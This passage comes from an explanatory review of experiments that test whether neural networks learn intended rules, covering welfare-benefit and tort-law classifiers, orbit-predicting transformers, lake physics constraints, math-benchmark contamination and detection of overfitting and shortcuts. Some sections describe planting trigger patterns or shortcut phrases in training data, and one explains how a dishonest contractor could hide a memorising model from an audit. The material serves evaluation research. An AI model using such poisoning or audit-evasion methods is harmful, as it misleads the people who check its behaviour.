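| Always "eligible" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

The earlier failure recurred. Training on twenty times as much data of the original kind raised the score on the distance test from 50% to 64%, whereas changing the kind of unqualified applicant in the training data raised it to 86% with no extra data. Networks trained with both changes also placed the age thresholds correctly at 60 and 65.

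A network could ignore age and distance completely and still score about 99.8% on the ordinary test, because a randomly generated person in the ranges that Steging and colleagues used has only about a 1.4% chance of meeting conditions 2 to 5 together. A developer who used ordinary test scores to choose between the two networks trained on 50,000 cases would pick the one that gets the age condition wrong 40% of the time.

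With the small training set, however, the repair lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.0% to 96.1%. Whether the repair is worth this loss depends on which kinds of applicant the network will be used to assess.

The networks were large enough to represent the two difficult conditions, age and distance. Steging and colleagues showed this by training networks of the same design on a simpler benefit with only those two conditions and no irrelevant numbers. The networks learned both conditions to an accuracy of about 98% or more, even without single-failure training cases. Because the experiment removed four conditions and all the irrelevant numbers at once, it can't separate their effects.

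Other kinds of programs have also had trouble with this benefit. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, reviews several attempts. A program called HeRo, which induces logical rules from data, reached high accuracy with rules that left out contributions entirely. Another system let an expert explain why it had misclassified particular cases. After six explanations its rules were nearly perfect, with only the distance threshold slightly off. This method also uses domain knowledge to repair a system, and it takes less preparation than a new training set, but somebody still has to know why the system misclassified those six cases.

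Bench-Capon acknowledged this limit. To build the cases that fail only one condition, he needed to know all six conditions, which the network was supposed to discover.

### A real rule from Dutch law

Steging and colleagues then applied the method to a real rule, the part of the Dutch Civil Code that says when someone must repair damage they have caused. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", their version is

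duty = cau ∧ dmg ∧ (ift ∨ ila ∨ ico) ∧ (vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus)) ∧ ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp).

There must be damage (dmg), and the act must have caused it (cau). The act must be imputable to the person, either because it was their fault (ift) or because the law (ila) or common opinion (ico) makes them answerable for it. The act must also be unlawful, which it is if it breaks an unwritten rule of proper conduct (vun), or if it violates a statutory duty (vst) or somebody's right (vrt) without justification (jus). As an exception, the duty to repair lapses if the person violated a statute whose purpose (prp) was not to prevent this kind of damage.

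Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and the duty exists in 112 of them. The researchers trained networks on 500 cases, half with the duty and half without, and could test each network on all 1,024.

To isolate imputability, one keeps every other part of the rule satisfied, which is possible in 16 ways, and runs through all eight combinations of the three imputability facts. This gives 128 cases. The duty exists in all of them except the 16 in which none of the three facts holds, so a network that always answers "yes" scores 87.5%. (In their text, Steging and colleagues attach the names "imputability" and "unlawfulness" to the two bracketed conditions the other way round. The wording of the Code and the sizes of their test sets both fit the naming used here.)

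On ordinary test data, the networks trained on 500 cases were right 98% to 99% of the time. On the imputability test they scored between 91% and 94%, only a little above the 87.5% that always answering "yes" would score. On the corresponding test for unlawfulness they scored between 93% and 96%, compared with 66.7% for always answering "yes".

One published figure does not fit the others. Steging and colleagues report that the three-layer network's mean output on the 16 non-imputable cases was 0.875, and conclude that it wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of them, which would be 14 cases. But they also report that the same network was 91.45% accurate, which means about 11 mistakes in all 128 cases. Even if every mistake were among the 16, the network would have been wrong on only 68% of them. Outputs between 0 and 1 do not explain the difference either, because with 68% of the outputs at 1 and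 the rest just below the cut-off of 0.5, the mean would be at most 0.84. The unlawfulness results have a similar mismatch: the mean output on 56 negative cases is 0.018, but the accuracy implies about 12 mistakes. Since 14/16 is 0.875 and 1/56 is 0.018, the outputs may come from a single network and the accuracies from an average over 50 networks.

The conclusion that the networks "largely ignored" imputability still holds after the correction for the networks with one and three hidden layers, which got about 11 of the 16 cases wrong. It is too strong for the network with two hidden layers, which got about seven wrong.

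The make-up of the training data probably explains much of this. Steging and colleagues state that the 500 training cases covered 35.35% of all possible cases, or 362, which equals all 112 cases with a duty plus 250 of the 912 without. If so, the networks had trained on every case with a duty, but on average only about four of the 16 non-imputable ones. Half of the ordinary test would then also consist of cases they had trained on, so the 98% would overstate how well they handle new cases.

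When Steging and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 cases that covered all the possibilities, the networks scored between 99.5% and 100% on every test. These scores are weak evidence that the networks learned a rule, because a lookup table would do equally well, as the researchers point out.

Their general method has three steps: check that the network's ordinary accuracy is high enough to justify further tests, build a test set for each condition that matters, and compare the outputs with what the rule requires. They liken it to unit testing, in which programmers test one component at a time against known answers. The tort-law results also suggest that a test set should contain enough cases in which the condition fails, and that researchers should report results on those cases separately, since 112 easy "yes" cases can hide mistakes on 11 of the 16 others.

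### From planetary orbits to a force law

With a few yes-or-no facts, a researcher can list the cases and read off the mistakes. A network that predicts long sequences of numbers calls for a different approach. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose an example with a famous history. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of force,

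F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would acquire anything like it.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, was trained to predict where each planet in a simulated solar system would be next. It had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last known position.

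To test for Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned the network, continuing its training with a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for the law that its predictions followed. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance between the planet and the sun.

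To check that the search could find the right law, Vafa and colleagues also ran it on the predictions of a very simple predictor. This predictor was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues interpret the five formulas as a sign that the network applies a different law to each sample. But all the samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so a simpler explanation is that no short formula fit the predictions well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network had not learned to predict forces using Newton's law.

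### The inductive bias probe

Poor force predictions could be a peculiarity of one task, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Any learning method that sees only a few examples has to guess how the pattern continues, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit will look for a pattern in terms of masses, distances and velocities. If the network has learned the same description of the world, its guesses should depend on the same quantities.

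For the orbits, the probe works as follows.

1. The researchers specify the state, which is the information that determines everything else according to the domain model. Here it consists of the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
2. They create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the answer is some randomly chosen weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
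3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which gives 100 networks.
4. They run all 100 networks on the same held-out inputs.
5. For pairs of these inputs, they measure how far apart the networks' answers are.
6. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.
7. They sort the pairs into 20 groups by how far apart the oracle's answers are, and plot the network's average difference for each group against the oracle's.

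If the network generalised like the oracle, the points would lie on a 45-degree line, but they were far from it. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in almost the same state. The probe tests only whether the answers vary with the orbit's state as they should. It doesn't require any single answer to be correct, since 100 examples may be compatible with several continuations.

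Vafa and colleagues varied their set-up in several ways to check whether it had caused the failure. They trained a new network on systems of only two bodies with similar masses, and made the probe easier by providing two answers from every sequence to be continued. The points still lay away from the line, and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force does fall with distance, but far too steeply at long range, and the formula omits the second mass.

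The researchers also gave a small version of the force task to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though the masses are constant within a system, so an inverse-square law would have required only one number per system. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the researchers did not fine-tune these models or run the full probe on them. The test is too small, and the models too old, to show much about language models in general.

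For domains with a finite number of states, the probe has a simpler form. For example, a marker might start at position 1 on a line of five positions. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The researchers assign each position the answer 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network on examples. They then measure how often two sequences that end in the same position get the same answer, and how often sequences that end in different positions get different answers. Both scores run from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although every move it ranked as most likely was legal. The LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

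In the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. These scores warrant some caution because they depend heavily on how many examples the researchers use. Raising the number from 10 to 500 lowered the trained transformer's first score from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its second from 0.36 to 0.85.

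Training on Othello did help with other tasks. For example, the trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces on the board 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though its generalisations from small datasets did not follow the board closely.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks learned something closer to the list of legal next moves. To predict a move, a network only needs to know enough about the board to tell which moves are allowed, and different boards can allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. In the probe, all five network designs were also more likely to confuse two different boards if both allowed the same moves. This resembles the welfare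 benefit experiment, where the networks learned as much of the rule as the training task rewarded.

### Why the force law was missing

In a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identify three reasons the transformer did not find Newton's law and examine what would have to change for it to do so.

One problem lies in how Vafa and colleagues presented positions to the network. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than any two words, so it has to learn from the data which bins are adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that the original trained network had only partly learned this. The best linear fit from its internal representation to the true coordinates accounted for 86% of their variation, and a circular orbit came out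 as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without reliable positions, the network cannot compute reliable distances, so it cannot compute the r² in the force law.

Using fewer bins helps. In experiments with simple waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the map equally good when the number of bins doubled. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers is simpler still, but Vafa and colleagues found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set they tried.

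Even so, the network did not acquire Newton's law. The remaining cause was how much of the past it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, if the time step Δt is short, the last two positions are enough to work out the next one:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration comes from the force. A network that sees only two positions has to find something equivalent to the force in order to predict well. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

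Liu and colleagues tested this by checking how well a weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce various physical quantities, with 1 being a perfect match. With a history of two positions, the match was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse, so the network resembled Newton's model more than Kepler's. With 100 positions, the match was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse, so it resembled Kepler's more.

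The networks with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, so if Liu and colleagues had chosen by test accuracy, they would have rejected the network that represented the force. Bench-Capon had found the same problem in his welfare networks, where the network that performed best did not have the soundest basis for its answers.

The reply may not answer the original objection. Being able to read the force off a network's internal values does not show that the network would use it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly because of this weakness, and Liu and colleagues did not run that probe. Liu and colleagues also used simpler simulations, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changes. The force per unit of mass then depends only on distance, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would learn the role of the masses. Limiting the history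 to two positions also builds domain knowledge into the network, because its designers knew what kind of law they were looking for.

The simulated planets move in ellipses, so Kepler's description is a true domain rule for these orbits. Relying on it becomes a fault in the network that fits ellipses only when someone uses that network where the rule fails, for example where a third large body disturbs the orbit.

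### When only part of the rule is known

These experiments show that a network can be 99% accurate and still miss a third of the conditions that determine the answer. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose both the rules and the cases. Bench-Capon says that his result depends on how the failures are distributed. He suggests that real claims may look more like his second training set, since people who fail several conditions are unlikely to apply. In that case an ordinary training set would already contain many near misses, and the problem would be smaller. But checking this requires knowing the conditions.

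Real labels also contain mistakes. Steging and colleagues mention that actual decisions about welfare benefits often have a high error rate, whereas every generated case is labelled correctly. When a network trained on real decisions breaks the rule, it may be reproducing an official's error.

Perhaps the largest difference is that much of the difficult work is already done in the artificial cases. The tort-law networks received "common opinion makes the person answerable" as a yes-or-no input, but deciding whether that is true in a particular dispute can be the hardest part of a judge's job, and there is no formula for it. For most medical or photographic data, nobody could write a description as complete as the ten facts and one formula of the Dutch example.

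The inductive bias probe has a similar limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. It needs a fully specified domain model to compare the network with. If the network fails, the probe does not show what the network relies on instead, so researchers have to propose alternatives, such as the list of legal moves, and test each one.

Building a dedicated test set requires less knowledge, since one condition is enough to start. An investigator who knew only about the pensionable age could take real applications that officials had approved, change each applicant's age to 30, and see whether the network still output "yes". The approval is evidence that the applicant met all the other conditions. This test would have exposed the fault in Bench-Capon's first networks even if the investigator didn't know the complete rule. It would not have revealed the distance condition, which an investigator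 would have had to know about or suspect before testing it.

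## Experiments on detecting overfitting

The usual test for overfitting, a comparison of accuracy on training and held-out data, requires no knowledge of the subject, but it produces a single number, which does not identify the faulty predictions. It also uses up labelled examples, and it fails if the held-out examples have leaked into the training data. Domain rules can help with these problems. (The target here is overfitting in the strict sense, unlike that of DISCO, whose "overfittings" are shortcuts.)

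### Ten flipped labels

Suppose a known rule labels 100 training cases, and someone then flips ten of the labels by mistake. A network that memorises the labels scores 100% on the training data but breaks the rule on ten cases, while a network that has learned the rule scores 90% and breaks it on none. The overfitted network therefore has the higher training accuracy. An investigator who knows the rule can detect the overfitting without held-out data by checking the predictions against the rule, which also shows her which ten to examine.

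The usefulness of held-out data depends on how the memorising network treats new cases. Suppose that one in ten of the held-out labels is wrong too. If the network copies the label of the most similar training case, and similar cases always have the same correct answer, it breaks the rule on about 10% of new cases. It agrees with the held-out labels 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both labels are right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when both are wrong), while the network that learned the rule agrees 90% of the time. But a large network might memorise the ten exceptions and follow the rule everywhere else, in which case it would also score 90% on held-out data. The drop from 100% on the training data would show that it had memorised something, but the memorising would not harm its answers on new cases.

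However, a genuine exception looks the same as a memorised error. Suppose the rule is that birds can fly, and the ten cases are correctly labelled penguins. The network that scores 100% is now right about every case and the one that follows the rule is wrong about ten, but the counts are the same as before. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to label the ten cases again, or find out what they have in common and collect more like them. Random clerical errors probably have nothing in common, whereas other penguins will also break the rule. With only one exceptional case, there may be no way to tell.

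### Counting violations without labels

An investigator can also count rule violations on unlabeled inputs. Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues did this in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (2017) with networks that predict a lake's temperature from the weather, the date and the depth. Some years and seasons have almost no temperature measurements, but on every date the water's density must not decrease with depth, because denser water sinks.

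The networks predict temperature, so the researchers convert it to density with a standard formula,

ρ = 1000 × (1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))),

where Y is the temperature in °C and ρ the density in kilograms per cubic metre. If a network predicts 10 °C at a depth of 6 metres and 11 °C half a metre further down, the densities are 999.73 and 999.63. It has put heavier water on top of lighter water, which breaks the rule. A prediction of 1 °C at the surface and 3 °C below is fine, because water is densest at about 4 °C.

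For Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, Karpatne and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 measurements and tested them on a separate period. They also checked whether the networks' predictions followed the density rule at about 300,000 combinations of date and depth, most of which had no measurement. A plain network had a typical test error of 1.18 °C, lower than the 1.69 °C of a conventional physical simulation, but the network's predictions broke the density rule on almost 73% of dates. When they gave the network the simulation's output as an extra input, its test error fell further, but its predictions still broke the rule on about 72% of dates.

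On one date in October 2012, the network with the extra input made predictions reasonably close to the lake measurements at all three measured depths. But below 6 metres, deeper than any of the measurements, its predicted density started to fall. Testing on held-out measurements from the same three depths would not have revealed this.

The 73% figure is a share of dates, and each date has about 23 depths on average, so one small inversion may be enough to make a whole date count as a violation. When wind has mixed the lake to a nearly uniform temperature, an error of a few hundredths of a degree could cause one. A follow-up, *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018), averaged the violations over every date and depth instead. On Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the average was 0.19 for a plain network and 0.20 for a recurrent one, which carries information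 forward from earlier days. The recurrent network had the lower test error (1.60 °C against 1.88 °C) but broke the rule slightly more often, so test error and rule violations measure different things.

A model that satisfies the rule can also be inaccurate. In the same comparison, the physical simulation had almost no violations but the largest error, 2.65 °C.

Karpatne and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty for violations. For each pair of neighbouring depths, the penalty is max(0, density above − density below), averaged over all pairs and dates. The violations fell to nearly zero, but this isn't independent evidence, because the researchers counted them on the same inputs they had used for the penalty. The test error is independent, and it fell to 0.73 °C. On Lake Mendota the penalty reduced the test error less, from 1.93 °C to 1.79 °C. The lower test errors suggest that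 part of the original error came from patterns that the density rule excludes, though the experiment can't show whether the network had memorised them or guessed badly where it had no data.

A later design, *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (2019), bases the network's structure on the same physics. Once a network has been trained or built to obey a rule, counting its violations of that rule reveals little, so the investigator needs a second rule that the network has not been made to obey. For a lake, one such rule could be that the change in average temperature must match the heat the lake gains and loses.

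### Fresh cases for arithmetic

The density rule only excludes some wrong answers, but the rules of arithmetic give the right one, so researchers can generate new test problems with known answers. This matters most for language models, which are networks trained to continue text. For years, developers measured these models' reasoning with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. These problems are on the internet, where language models get training text, so the training data may have included the test problems that were meant to be held out.

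For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems by human writers. A fair comparison requires the new problems to be as hard as the old ones, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may even be slightly easier.

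Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test problems tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation was one cause. Models that had memorised some answers could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved more than half of them.

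Writing problems by hand is expensive, and a template can produce any number of them. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one template, somebody peels N₁ shrimps a minute, sautés N₂ of them in T minutes, and has to prepare a given total. The answer is

total/N₁ + (total/N₂) × T.

With N₁ = 6, N₂ = 30, T = 10 and a total of 90, this comes to 45 minutes. With N₁ = 5, N₂ = 20, T = 8 and a total of 100, it comes to 60. A model that has memorised "45" gets the second version wrong. Like the formula in the tort-law study, the template labels every case it generates.

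Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names in a problem had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, and also draw the much broader conclusion that these models match patterns instead of reasoning.

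The evidence for even the first explanation is weaker than it looks. With only 100 original problems, a model whose true accuracy is 87% will often score three or four points higher or lower by chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objects that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the originals as exact, and recommends a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions. Comparing each original problem with its own 50 versions would probably be more sensitive than either test.

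Their table of results also contains a likely mistake. The basic Gemma-7b and the variant trained to follow instructions have the same score on the new versions, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. This makes the basic model's drop the largest in the table. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test, the basic model scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, but Phi-2's drop grew to 20 points.

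In that repetition, 15 models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families all scored lower on the new versions, some by only a fraction of a point. The consistency of these drops is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because the models all answered the same problems. If the numbers in the originals were slightly easier than those the templates produce, every model would score lower without having memorised anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues report somewhat more three-digit answers in the new versions, though two of the models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly. GSM1k is better evidence on this point because people tried both sets of problems.

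Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. Phi-3-mini fell to 18% on such problems and o1-preview, the best of the models, to 77.4%. This serious fault is a shortcut rather than overfitting in the strict sense. Ordinary school problems include only numbers that are needed, so a model that always uses every number would do well on any held-out set of them.

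### Newer language models

By 2024, school arithmetic with new numbers was no longer a demanding test for the strongest models, as GPT-4o's near-zero drop showed. *VAR-MATH* (2025) applies the same idea to competition mathematics. Light-R1-7B-DS, a small model further trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding right answers), fell from 78.6% to 54.9% on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American school competition. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, fell by less than 5%.

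*VAR-MATH* attributes the small models' drops partly to contamination, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the AIME, a harder competition, Light-R1-7B-DS fell from 40.8% to 23.8% on the 2024 problems and from 32.7% to 17.1% on the 2025 problems. The newest problems are the least likely to have been in the training data, yet they show the largest proportional drop. The scoring may contribute, because the benchmark gives credit only when a model solves every version of a problem. A model that solves any one version 90% of the time would score only 59% on problems with five independent versions, even if it had memorised nothing.

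Random versions of a problem may also miss the ones a model gets wrong. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026) therefore searches each template for its hardest versions. It collects a model's correct solutions to a template and uses the numbers inside the network to measure how far its solution to another version is from them. This distance predicts mistakes fairly well. For one Llama model, wrong solutions to GSM-Symbolic problems had a larger distance than right ones 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions with the largest distances. Accuracy fell up to five times as much on these versions as on random ones.

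These drops are hard to interpret as overfitting, since the search deliberately selects difficult versions. Mondorf and colleagues found that solutions at medium distances mostly contained small arithmetic errors, which a model can make without having memorised anything. Their method is good for finding failures, but measuring overfitting requires new cases of the same difficulty as the old ones.

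Another approach is to give the model only part of the problem. If it gives the right answer after receiving only the first 40% of the text, it probably remembers the problem, because the question itself is usually missing. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered 82.2% of the MATH-500 problems correctly with the full text and 13.2% with the first 40%. On the 2025 AIME, it solved five of 30 problems with the full text and none with 80% of it or less. On LiveMathBench, it solved 8% with the full text and 5% with the first 40%, so lucky guesses may account for some of the correct answers on other sets too.

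*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that small open models still show signs of having trained on the old tests. Its contamination scores for MATH, another public benchmark, range from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 15% for an older baseline model. The researchers then kept the wording of the GSM8K problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, and every model's score fell to zero. They take this as evidence that the original scores came from memorised text. Because the models are all small, these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

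### Patterns that occur only a few times

A network can also learn a pattern from so few examples that neither held-out accuracy nor a general check on new cases is likely to reveal it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a meaningless pattern, such as a small square in a corner or a faint layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. The domain rule is that a square in the corner has no bearing on whether a digit is a zero. To measure how far a network broke this rule, they added the pattern to each test image and counted how often the predicted probability of the class that had the pattern in training rose by more than a threshold (0.1 for ten classes).

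With the strongest noise pattern, one to three examples in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 images were enough to raise this score noticeably. The result held for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small photographs. Networks learned the small, localised patterns less readily.

Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed. For handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% in all the networks, whether the training data contained no altered images or 5,000. This is unsurprising. If three in 60,000 images carry the pattern, a test set of 10,000 from the same source has only about a 39% chance of containing any. Such an image would also belong to the chosen class, so the network would probably classify it correctly.

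When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images of other classes, accuracy fell markedly for networks trained on about 10 to 100 altered images. Strong noise also lowered the accuracy of networks that had not been trained on it, so the right baseline is the accuracy of those networks on noisy images, not accuracy on clean images.

Another experiment used natural photographs, with a setting such as autumn as the rare pattern. The researchers removed all the autumn pictures from the training data, then put back a few that showed one kind of object, such as aeroplanes. They then measured how often the network mistook other objects in autumn scenes for aeroplanes. In five of nine trials with different settings and objects, ten such pictures out of more than 55,000 caused a significant increase in these mistakes.

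The square most clearly illustrates why so few examples suffice. If a corner of the image is black in all the training examples without the square, the weights on those pixels don't affect the network's output for those examples, so nothing in the training data keeps the weights small. A penalty on large weights does keep them small. Yang and colleagues found that using such a penalty or adding random noise to the training images reduced the effect without much loss of accuracy, but neither method removed it completely.

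These rare patterns fall between overfitting and shortcuts. They occur by chance in a few training examples, but they don't hurt performance on new data from the same source. The researchers could measure them because they knew which pattern to add. With real data, someone would first have to suspect that the corner of the image mattered.

### Counterfactual Simulation

*Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting* (Chatterjee and Mishchenko, 2020) looks for rare patterns without domain knowledge or held-out data. In its scenario, a client has commissioned a model from a contractor she doesn't trust. All the available data are public, so the contractor could have trained on every example, and the client has nothing new to test the model on. She can, however, inspect the model's inner workings.

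Counterfactual Simulation first translates the model into a logic circuit, a large network of simple gates whose signals are all 0 or 1. It then runs every training example through the circuit and records how often each signal takes each value. A value that a signal takes for at most l training examples is "l-rare". The method then runs the examples again and flips every signal that has an l-rare value. If the model depended on those values, its training accuracy falls.

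A lookup table is the extreme case. It compares an input with each stored training image in turn, so for every image there is a signal that equals 1 for that image alone. Flipping these signals prevents the table from matching any training image, so it gives the same default answer to every input and its accuracy falls to chance.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested three networks of the same design on handwritten digits. They trained two on the correct labels, one for 2 passes through the data and the other for 100, and the third on labels shuffled at random. The table shows how much training accuracy each network lost when the researchers flipped the values that occurred for at most 64 of the 60,000 training images.

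| Training | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Loss at l = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 2 passes | 97% | 97% | 1.4% |
| Correct labels, 100 passes | 99.9% | 98.2% | about 20% |
| Random labels, 300 passes | 91.3% | 9.7% | about 45% |

Ranking the networks by loss gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and held-out accuracy, and computing the losses requires no held-out images. But a larger loss does not always mean a worse network. The network trained for 100 passes had a much larger loss than the one trained for two, yet it was more accurate on new images.

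About 90% of the training images in the network with random labels produced no signal value unique to that image. The network must therefore have used patterns that several images shared, even though the labels were meaningless, so it was less like a lookup table than one might expect.

In a larger version of the flipped-labels example, Chatterjee and Mishchenko gave random labels to half of the training images and trained 38 networks for different lengths of time. The networks trained for longer memorised more of the wrong labels. When they flipped rare values, the accuracy of these networks fell first, towards about 50%, because classifying the wrongly labelled images depended more on rare values than classifying the other images did. Flipping signals at random separated the networks less clearly. The earlier caveat also applies here, since classifying a correctly labelled penguin among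 thousands of flying birds may also depend on a rare value.

The method also worked for random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. A forest trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than one trained on correct labels. But the method failed when comparing different types of model. The network with two passes, which had not overfitted, lost accuracy faster than the forest with random labels, which had overfitted completely.

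The result of flipping rare values depends on how a circuit is built as well as on what it computes. For example, a circuit that takes three inputs, a, b and c, and outputs a can be built wastefully from four parts, one for each combination of b and c. Each part outputs 1 only when a is 1 and its own combination occurs. If the training data consist of all eight possible inputs, each part outputs 1 exactly once. Flipping these rare values makes the circuit always output 0, but a circuit that outputs a directly is unaffected.

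A dishonest contractor can also exploit this to hide a lookup table from the client's test. The table can test single bits of the input, each chosen to divide the remaining stored images roughly in half, instead of comparing the input with one image after another. Such a decision tree can store every training label while producing few rare values, so the test would find little wrong with it. Chatterjee and Mishchenko therefore conclude that the method is unsuitable in an adversarial setting. It is more useful to a developer who wants to compare networks of one design and controls how they are converted into circuits.

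It would probably also miss the square in the corner. A signal that detects the square would have a rare value, but the few training images that contain the square still look like zeros. After the flip, the network would most likely still classify them correctly, and even if it didn't, three mistakes in 60,000 would barely change the training accuracy.

Rearranging the lookup table does not help it answer new cases, so a client who could generate new cases with known answers would expose it immediately. She would need only a template to generate arithmetic problems, but for handwritten digits she would have to find people to write them.

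## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

Nobody can write down the complete rule that determines the right answer for a photograph or film review, so researchers can't derive a full set of test cases from it as they did for the welfare benefit. Instead, they can add a false pattern to the training data. Since they know exactly what they added, they know what a method for finding faults should report.

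In these experiments, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, for example by putting the same four words at the start of most negative reviews. They train a network and confirm that it relies on those words. Then they apply the fault-finding method, without giving it any information about the shortcut, and check whether the words appear in the method's output.

If the researchers skip the second stage, they can't interpret a miss. The method may have overlooked a shortcut that the network uses, or the network may never have learned it. One way to confirm that the network relies on the shortcut is to put the four words at the start of positive test reviews and see whether it now classifies those reviews as negative. A fair trial also needs some networks without the shortcut, because a method that flags everything would find every planted shortcut.

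### Phrases that fix a prediction

DISCO, Zhang and colleagues' method for text classifiers, produces behaviour rules of the form "phrase → prediction". In their extreme example, all the book reviews in the training data are positive and all the film reviews are negative. A network trained on these reviews might classify "this book is badly written" as positive because it has learned to rely on the words "this book". DISCO looks for such phrases in three steps.

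1. It lists the word sequences that occur often in the training data. For Movies, a collection of film reviews, a sequence had to be four to ten words long and occur in at least 20 reviews.
2. It measures how strongly each sequence is associated with one of the network's predictions, and drops those with a weak association.
3. It places each remaining sequence in other contexts and keeps the sequence if the network still tends to make the same prediction.

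The measure in the second step is normalised pointwise mutual information. For a sequence s and a prediction y,

NPMI(s; y) = log(P(y | s) / P(y)) / (−log P(s, y)).

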